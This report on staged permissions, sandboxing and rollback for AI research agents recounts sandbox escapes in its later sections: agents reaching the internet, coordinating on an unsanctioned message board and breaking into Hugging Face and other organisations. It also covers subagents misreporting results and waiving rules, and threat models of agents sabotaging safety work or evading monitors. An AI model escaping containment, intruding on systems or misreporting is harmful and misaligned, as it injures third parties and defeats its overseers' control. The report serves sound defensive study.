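# Staged permissions and rollback plans for AI agents that do research

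## AI research agents and what it means to widen their permissions in stages

An AI research agent is an AI model that uses tools to write code, run experiments and report results over many steps. AI developers are especially interested in these agents because much of the work of building an AI system is software work, such as preparing data, training a model, measuring it, then changing something and measuring again. To do this work, an agent needs access to code, data, computing power and networks. Under staged permissions, a developer grants this access in stages, with tests before each stage and conditions for stopping the work. A rollback plan sets out in advance how to return to an earlier state.

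### The parts of a research agent

The model in an AI research agent only produces text. Software around it, called a scaffold, scans the text for requests to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out each request and feeds the output back to the model, which produces the next request, and so on for hours or days. The commands run in an execution environment, usually a rented or simulated computer. Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) let the agent act on systems outside that computer, such as an email account or a cloud service account with money in it.

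*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent in detail. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and used OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had full use of the open web and of a Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Amazon's cloud. It also had a Gmail account, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs), and one paid use of a paper-review service. It could start helper agents, called subagents, to take over part of a job.

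What a research agent can do depends on its scaffold and files as well as its model. A fault in OpenClaw kept crashing the agent's sessions, so the team added a patch that restarted the agent and pointed it back to its project files. In one run this happened 14 times, and each time the agent lost the context it had built up and continued from its notes. A developer who changes the model, the scaffold or the files therefore has a different agent for the purpose of permissions.

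### One experiment, permission by permission

A permission is anything the agent is technically able and allowed to read, change, run, spend or contact. Kirgis and colleagues set two projects, and one of them shows how many permissions an ordinary experiment needs. The agent had to design an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new records differ from the old ones. The alarm had to go off when accuracy dropped, but not when the data changed harmlessly.

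The agent began by reading the literature, which required permission to access the web. Writing and testing code required permission to change files and run programs on the virtual machine. The agent downloaded tables from OpenML, a public collection, and altered them to imitate a change in the records. The experiments needed GPUs, so the agent rented them, which meant spending money and starting computers other than its own. Four of the rented machines crashed repeatedly because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault.

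The agent's first ideas for an alarm failed, so it settled on a paper reporting a negative result. It started a subagent to review the draft and went through ten rounds of review and revision. It also uploaded drafts to outside reviewing sites and collected the replies from its Gmail account. This required permission to contact strangers and send them the project's contents. By the end, it had spent $1,235 on the model and $69 on GPUs.

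An agent may be able to do things it is not allowed to do. The team gave the agents written rules on how long to explore before settling on an approach, and on the length of the paper. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both finished papers exceeded the length limit. A tenth page does little harm, but an instruction never to contact outsiders would have been given in the same way, and there is little reason to expect the agents to follow it more reliably. A developer who wants to be sure that an agent sends no email should not give it an email account.

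### What such agents can do now

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days to work on each question and could not see the original work. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

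The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to handle logistics, extend a deadline and ask for more readable prose. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers scored poorly on a scale of one to six. The one about the alarm got a one, and the one about language model personas got a two. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents dropped their ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. When the reviewing subagent criticised a draft, they added caveats and narrowed the claims.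 Neither started over, though more than half of the model budget was left.

These findings may not generalise far, because the sample is two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. Several core team members have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. However, a rerun of the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold Codex, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Two team members call the findings tentative in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and they expect quick progress wherever success is easy to check, as in making existing systems more efficient.

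The later paper *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and completed five papers on them. AI reviewers rated these at or near the standard of a conference workshop but below the main conference, with low marks for novelty. Nobody had calibrated those ratings against human decisions, and in the shadow evaluations one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting drafts of both papers that the human experts later rejected. The five papers are better evidence that an agent can finish a paper unaided than that it can write a good one.

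For permissions, the engineering result matters more than the rejections, because an agent with poor scientific judgement can still rent machines, send files to strangers and mishandle a password. Kirgis and colleagues report that in one run the agent saved an access token in the project's code repository, where anyone who could read the code could have taken it. They also found five cases of subagents inventing or misreporting results, all caught by the main agent, which had been told to double-check. They found no sign that the agents had deliberately hidden or misrepresented data, so these look like errors, which a developer still has to plan for.

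### Stages, gates, tripwires and rollback

The agents in this study had all their permissions from the first hour, which makes sense for a test of ability. A developer less sure of the agent could run the same project in stages, each with a named set of permissions and its own supervision. The first stage might allow the agent to use the virtual machine and a folder of papers and datasets that a person has copied in, with no network access, while a researcher reads the log every evening. A second stage might add GPU rental up to $100, and a third might add the web and email.

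A gate is a decision point between two stages, which the agent can pass only if it has produced specified evidence. A gate is useful only to the extent that whoever can open it is independent of the agent. Kirgis and colleagues used the word for something smaller, a rule that the agent could not start writing its paper during the first 48 hours. The rule controlled the order of the work and gave no new access, but it shows why independence matters. A subagent could waive the wait if it rated the exploration as sufficient. In the personas project, it did so at the first request, and exploration ended after about five hours.

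A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that stops the work or lowers permissions when it occurs. A good example is a credential appearing in the repository, since a simple scanning program can check for it and nobody has to argue about whether it happened. The condition is set in advance because a team with a deadline will find reasons to carry on.

Rollback means returning permissions, code, data or the model itself to an earlier state. After the token incident, a developer could restore the repository to the version before the mistake. But anyone who had copied the token could still use it, so the developer would also have to cancel it and issue a new one. Rollback cannot retract the drafts that the agent uploaded to reviewing sites, even if the developer restores the virtual machine.

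### Why a developer's own use is different

Kirgis and colleagues rented a finished product, whereas OpenAI makes its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, accordingly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. Internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model for practical work before or without a public release, is already routine. In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) reports that figure but warns that all the data come from OpenAI.

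The models that staff use may be unfinished, and some have no safeguards. Researchers testing a model often work with a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the public version's guardrails, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Such variants were among the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment that month and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

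Staff can also give a model more access than a customer can. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the OpenAI statement on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists what employees can open to a model in internal deployment: wider internet access and the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Some of that code trains the next model, and some monitors the current one. Transformer notes Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. A bad line of code that an agent introduces into a developer's training system could affect every later model, rather than just one customer's project.

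Outside checks are also limited. At the time of Transformer's article, California's SB 53 was the only one of three American state laws on frontier AI safety in force. It requires developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use but sets no minimum standard for those practices.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes what could go wrong as agents take over more of this work. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its scenarios are arguments about what might happen, based on little observed behaviour at the time. In one group of scenarios, agents with goals of their own sabotage safety work. They might plant harmful material in training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when evaluating another model. In another group, agents use the company's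 computers for unauthorised work, such as research on defeating the monitors.

Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards. Two should be in place by the time agents do most of a company's internal research and engineering, which they define as the point when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the company's engineers and researchers. By then, people at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and should have tools that detect serious misuse of computing power by agents. The other two safeguards apply at a possible later point, when agents could rapidly improve AI systems to catastrophic capabilities with little human help. The company should then promptly disclose new dangers to its home government and have security strong enough to stop outsiders, staff or the agents themselves from stealing the software. Clymer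 and colleagues also want controls to tighten step by step as automation grows, and an incident plan that restricts a suspect agent's access and shuts the agent down if necessary.

### The case for going in steps, and its price

An agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do, whether through sabotage or a mistake such as a misplaced token. Keeping them narrow while a developer has little reason to trust the agent limits the harm if the developer has misjudged it.

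Narrow permissions also give people time to learn how an agent behaves. A week of logs shows how it spends money, whether it follows instructions and how often its reports are false. The logs only cover what the agent was able to do, so they can't show how an agent without an email account would use one. A record also doesn't carry over from one agent to another. Given the same $3,000, Opus 4.8 left 59% unspent in the alarm project, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, spent it all in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

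The acceptable risk also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Let *B* be the value of the research that a new permission makes possible, *p* the probability that the agent does serious harm with it, and *L* the loss if it does. The step is worth taking when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/*L*. If the developer can undo the harm and the total loss is ten times *B*, the step is worthwhile at any risk below 10%. If nobody can undo the harm and the loss is a thousand times *B*, the risk has to be below 0.1%. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer who knows very little about an agent can still reasonably take a reversible step.

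But a developer can only reverse harm it has noticed. Suppose it detects the harm in time in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth the harm becomes permanent. The average loss is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109 times *B*, and the tolerable risk falls from 10% to about 0.9%. Missing one case in ten therefore removes most of the advantage of being able to reverse the harm. Clymer and colleagues raise this concern when they warn of tampering that is "hard to notice and costly to revert".

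Staged permissions slow research down. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI concedes that demanding stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training slows its releases. In a six-day project like the one above, three gates that each took a person a day to decide would add three days, and an agent without web access would have to wait for someone to copy in each paper it needed. Competition makes the delay harder to accept, since a company that restricts its agents may see a rival hand most of its research over to agents. Safety researchers use agents too, so a gate that treats every project alike will also delay work on making agents safer.

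## Defining the stages and the permissions each one carries

A developer planning stages first has to decide what will change from one to the next. An agent's permissions can expand in at least eight ways. It can get more access to code, data, networks, computing power, and credentials; it can run unattended for longer; the number of agents can grow; and people can review a smaller share of their work. The last three are about scale and supervision, but they affect how much harm an agent can do with the first five.

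### The dimensions of access

Access to code usually widens in three steps. An agent that can read a repository (the store of a project's code and its history) can study and copy the code. An agent that can propose changes can write a new version, but that version takes effect only when somebody else accepts it. An agent that can merge can put its own changes into the shared version, and everyone who uses that version then runs them. Repositories also have branches, parallel versions for trying things out, so a developer can let an agent merge into an experimental branch but not the main one.

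The effect of permission to read depends on how the company stores its code, though reading seems the mildest of the three. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report in which five people familiar with the matter described security concerns at OpenAI. Much of OpenAI's code was in one shared repository, where staff could look up technical details of projects unrelated to their own. An agent with the same access can search all of it far faster than a person. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems, and that the repository does not contain its models' numerical parameters.

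Reading data and changing it are also separate permissions. An agent that can change training data can alter the next model without changing any code. Network access can range from a few approved addresses to the whole internet. An agent with an account's credentials can do whatever the account holder can.

Computing power needs two budgets, one for experiments and one for running the agent itself. The second can be large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI also put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a hard question in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the company's November policy statement.

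A developer should set the limit on how long an agent may run unattended in elapsed time, because published figures about agents often measure something else. An Anthropic study quoted on Ftrain discusses a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure describes how hard the tasks are for a person, and an agent may finish them much sooner. In ordinary use of Anthropic's coding agent, 99.9% of turns ended within about 42 minutes.

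More time also gives an agent more chances to get past its other limits. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a model can reach. A newer model, which could work towards a goal for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

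The share of work reviewed means little unless the developer also says who reviews it and when. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. Anthropic could put the share reviewed at 100% if it counted the automated monitor, or close to zero if it counted only human review.

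### Why permissions have to be judged together

Two permissions can each be safe alone but dangerous together. An agent that can read unpublished research and access the web can leak that research. It couldn't if it had no way to send anything out, or nothing confidential to read, so a developer who rated each permission separately would have approved both. Eight dimensions make 28 pairs, and some dangers arise only from three or more permissions together.

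Granting one permission can also grant others that nobody listed. In OpenAI's July incident, 日本時事新聞 reports, access to an internal service for routine work also allowed contact with other agents and with the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. So besides listing what an agent may do, somebody has to work out, and preferably test, what the agent can achieve with everything on the list.

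The number of damaging tasks that get past review depends on how many tasks an agent does multiplied by the share that people don't review. Suppose that one task in 1,000 does damage that a reviewer would catch. If the agent does ten tasks a day and people review 20% of them, eight go unreviewed, and a damaging one gets through about every 125 days. If the agent does 200 tasks a day and people review them all, none gets through. If they review only 20% of the 200, 160 go unreviewed and a damaging one gets through about every six days. A developer who approved the larger volume and the lighter review in separate meetings might overlook their combined effect.

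### OpenAI's three stages and four layers

OpenAI's November statement describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes. Internal deployment takes the model out of that isolation, and external deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

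日本時事新聞 describes four layers of protection that OpenAI relies on throughout. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks it can touch. Blocking safeguards are programs that assess user requests and model actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring and response means looking for unusual behaviour, investigating it and stepping in if necessary. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone.

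According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company had named only three principles in August: monitoring, alignment and security. The four layers are easy to confuse with the "four-layer" system in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, but that system is a series of checks within monitoring alone.

How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage. During research, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's alignment. In internal deployment, the model has wider access, so sandboxing offers less protection and OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For example, it requires employees who use its coding agent Codex to run Auto-Review by default. This tool judges risky-looking actions and hands them back to the user. In external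 deployment, OpenAI also has AI agents and people investigate after the fact, looking for misuse across many accounts.

This scheme is weakest where it starts to rely more on alignment. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, but alignment becomes more important once the model leaves the sandbox. Before that step, the company tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, which is how reliably an overseer can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. If those tests miss a problem, the model will still have it when it gains more access and is less isolated.

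OpenAI's stages also do not widen every kind of access at once. The research stage can involve many agents, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and models there take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives both facts as reasons for strict controls at that stage. Research therefore combines narrow network access with a potentially very large number of agents. In external deployment, some permissions depend on the user. OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities for specialists it has vetted.

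Three stages are too coarse for planning a research agent's access. An agent that summarises Slack messages and an agent that merges code into the training system would both be in internal deployment, though a mistake by the second could do much more damage.

### Scales that grade autonomy

Several published scales grade autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without a person, although they look like lists of stages. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. It uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint, AI at AL3 can perform large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would, on its own, find a problem,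 work out what to do, test a solution and deploy it. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5.

An agent can be at AL4 whether it works in a closed sandbox or has full access to a training cluster (a large group of linked computers). Anthropic's 26% therefore measures how much work the company has handed over, but is a poor guide to what its agents could damage.

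OpenAI grades autonomy by the length and difficulty of tasks. In September it announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration*, its November update, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also reports success rates by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. This breakdown is more useful for setting permissions than the word "intern". It might support letting an agent monitor training runs while a person still launches them.

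*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces academic autonomy scales to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a consultant advises while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

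The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five user roles with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead. "Consultant" therefore refers to the person on one scale and the AI on the other. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses levels AL0 to AL4, so AL4 is its highest level, but AL4 is the second-highest on Anthropic's index.

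*TrustX* holds that higher autonomy requires more rigorous controls, which is reasonable when two agents have the same access. But an agent at the observer level can do little harm in a sandbox with a small budget, while an agent that acts only on command can delete a company's data if it has the password and misreads the command. Autonomy mostly corresponds to two of the eight dimensions, time unattended and review, so a developer still has to set the other six.

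### A running example

Consider an invented company that wants an agent to improve the way it trains small language models. The company plans four stages:

- **Stage 0:** The agent works in a sandbox with no network and can use 8 GPU-hours a task. People review all its output.
- **Stage 1:** The agent reads the repository and proposes changes, with 100 GPU-hours a day.
- **Stage 2:** The agent merges changes to experiment branches and launches jobs on the company's cluster. It has 1,000 GPU-hours a day and can do 200 tasks a day, of which people review 20%.
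- **Stage 3:** The agent runs projects of several days unattended.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so 100 a day keeps about four processors running around the clock, and 1,000 keeps about 42 running. At Stage 2, 200 tasks share 1,000 GPU-hours, an average of five each, which is less than the agent could use on a single task at Stage 0. But a daily limit alone would let one task use all 1,000, so if the company wants to prevent that, it also needs a limit per task.

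The steps are also uneven. Stage 1 mainly changes what the agent can read, while Stage 2 changes code access, computing power, volume and review at once. If failures rise in the first week of Stage 2, the company will struggle to tell which change caused them. Stage 3 mainly adds time, but if the daily budget stays the same, a three-day project can use 3,000 GPU-hours before anyone looks at the results.

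### Few stages or many

The company could split Stage 2 into three stages that allow merges first, then cluster jobs, then reduced review. Smaller steps make failures easier to trace, but they also add gates, and each stage has to last long enough for the company to learn something from it.

How long that takes depends on how many tasks people review. If an agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000, and reviewers always recognise the misbehaviour, they have to read about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. At 200 tasks a day, that takes 15 days with full review and 75 days with 20% review. The company would therefore do better to review everything for the first two weeks of Stage 2 and go down to 20% afterwards.

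But full review takes a lot of staff time. If each review takes 15 minutes, 200 tasks a day require 50 hours of review, which is more than six people's full-time work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code. A developer with few reviewers may have to limit the number of tasks, even if it has plenty of computing power.

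### Permissions per task, standing permissions and expiry dates

A standing permission is always on, while a per-task permission lasts only as long as the task. Per-task permissions limit what the agent can combine, because its access from earlier tasks has ended. But each one has to be granted. If a person does that 200 times a day, the approvals will soon mean little, a danger that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises about the approver role. At Stage 2, the company would need a program that grants routine requests by fixed rules and passes only the unusual ones to a person.

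Persistent agents keep running between tasks, which makes it tempting to give them standing permissions. OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it uses to run such agents. An agent with its own identity doesn't use an employee's account, so the company can cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee, and can tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee took an action.

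An expiry date ends a permission that everybody has forgotten, which would otherwise stay in force until somebody noticed it. Stage 2, for example, could lapse unless the company renews it every 30 days. However, a credential can expire in the middle of a long job and ruin it. At Stage 3, the company should therefore set the expiry date just after the planned end of each project, which also prevents a three-day project from running for three weeks unnoticed.

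### Whether a new model starts again at the bottom

A good record does not carry over to a new model, and a more capable model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained the old one, so the safest course after replacing a model is to send the agent back to Stage 0. But if each of the first three stages takes 15 days, the agent needs 45 days to reach Stage 3. A company that changes models every 60 days would have an agent at Stage 3 only a quarter of the time.

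The company can reduce the delay by repeating only the checks that depend on the model. A new model may change how the agent behaves when it runs into a limit, so the company has to observe that again. It does not change who reads the logs or whether the expiry dates work, so the results of those checks still hold.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing upcoming models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. A fixed wait gives people time to study the model, but unlike a gate, it ends on a set day whatever they have found, so a developer would still need evidence before widening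 the model's access.

### Permissions to withhold at every stage

An agent should never be able to change its own monitor, permissions or the code that grades its work. The company uses evidence from the monitor and the grading code to decide whether to open each gate, so an agent that could alter either could make its own record look good. An agent that could change its permissions could bypass the gates. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its attempts, the grading code also shapes the model, so tampering with it could affect how the model behaves in later work.

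OpenAI's published measures follow the same principle. In September the company released *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for one type of training. The guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts tamper-proof, for example in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for stopping research work. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, outside the programs that researchers write. If it goes down, the models' output stops, so an agent that disabled it would also stop its own work.

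Withholding direct access to the grading code is not enough, because that code usually depends on other code. If the agent in the running example can merge a change into a library the grading code uses, it can change its grades without opening the grading code. The company should therefore run the grading code and everything it depends on from a fixed copy that the agent cannot write to. The same limits must apply to any subagents. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a subagent could waive a waiting rule that the main agent had to follow.

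At a company where agents write most of the code, these restrictions limit how much agents can help build better monitors. The company can still let an agent propose a change to monitoring code, as at Stage 1, and have a person check and merge it. That person has to understand the change without relying on the agent's explanation, which takes time from reviewers, who are already the bottleneck.

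## The first stage: sandboxed work without live internet access

At Stage 0 of the running example, the agent works in a sandbox with no network access. The company knows less about the agent at this stage than at any later one, so the sandbox has to contain it even if it tries to escape. Developers build a sandbox from several layers, because each kind of isolation limits something different.

### What each layer limits

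The innermost layer restricts the privileges of the programs the agent runs. Every program runs under an account, and the operating system controls which files that account can open and which settings it can change. With a restricted account, an agent can edit its own project folder but can't read another user's files. Many sandboxes of this kind are containers, which give a program its own view of the files and the network. Containers share the core of the operating system with everything else running on it, so a flaw in that core can expose the whole machine.

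A virtual machine has its own operating system, and an agent that takes over that system still controls only the simulated computer. To reach the real computer, the agent would also have to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the simulation.

Neither layer stops the agent from sending data out if the machine has an internet connection. To prevent this, a developer needs a network perimeter, a set of firewalls and gateways that allow traffic only to approved addresses. In its November statement, OpenAI describes all three layers, including an outer perimeter that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet.

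Agents still need software packages, storage and somewhere to send their logs, which developers usually provide through services that many machines share. A shared service often has connections that the agents lack, and an agent that takes over the service can use those connections. Agents on separate machines can also use the service to leave messages for each other. A developer can prevent both problems by removing the service or giving each agent its own copy.

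Standing permissions make the takeover of a service worse. If a logging service can always log in to ten other systems, an agent that controls the service can too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing permissions. The company also now isolates even software that only processes a model's output, since a malicious file could take over the program that opens it.

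### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI made these changes after its sandbox failed in July 2026. At the time, each agent ran in a separate container without direct internet access. The agents could download software packages from an internal service, and many used the same credential to do so.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model, used only internally, on ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the most the models could do.

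On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible.

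*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

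The sandboxes therefore failed to isolate the agents from the internet or from each other. An agent that found something useful could pass it on to hundreds of others.

OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model has ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task. A developer that gives an agent an impossible task and plenty of time is also testing the sandbox, perhaps unintentionally.

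OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs had already used the package service to exchange notes and reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different flaw in the same software, which they could still reach.

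### Why one failure should not be enough

OpenAI's August post sets a rule for its rebuilt systems that taking over one workload or one supporting service should not be enough for an agent to reach the internet or other internal networks. A developer can check this by asking, for each component, what an agent could reach if it fully controlled that component. If controlling any one of them would give the agent internet access, the design needs another barrier.

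The barriers also have to be independent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the barriers share nothing, its chance of getting through both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If both depend on a service that the agent has a 0.5% chance of taking over, its total chance of escape is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *q* is the chance of taking over the service and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of getting through each barrier. That is about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high.

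A sandbox that is good enough for one agent may not be good enough for a thousand, especially if they can share what they find. The chance that at least one escapes grows with the number of agents. In a hypothetical case where 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.01% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%. At 0.51% each, it is more than 99%.

OpenAI's plan after the incident puts separate network controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, and the company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can still reach. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as wanting the limits to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts" to breach them.

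### Breaches without a break-out

A sandbox can also fail because somebody set it up wrongly. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

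In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company behind that website and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

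The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised this but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Six runs are too few to compare models, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they show that a sentence in a prompt gives little protection when the network is open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

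Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which a model had gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic found all four by scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* names Google as another company with reports of AI misbehaviour.

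Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. A separate firewall that blocked outgoing traffic would have contained the same mistake. Anthropic also wrote in September that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

The company now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices it does. By default, the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The tester checks this setup before every evaluation. Before the first run, the tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

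Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable, and to phrase restrictions as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If the network is misconfigured, an instruction still applies, but a claim that there is no internet access becomes false and can lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

Anthropic blocks outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters. It has also retired some shared services and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. A review of its recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources. The review found that models had used configuration errors, but none of these errors led to a breach outside the sandbox.

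### OpenAI's offline web

Many research tasks require reading the web, so cutting off the internet makes an agent much less useful unless the developer supplies a substitute. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed store of saved web pages where agents can browse, search and use applications. According to Engadget, the agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with authorised agents.

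OpenAI was already using the offline web when it announced this policy on 23 October 2026. A model got outside the offline web on 20 September, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and used a configuration error to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this.

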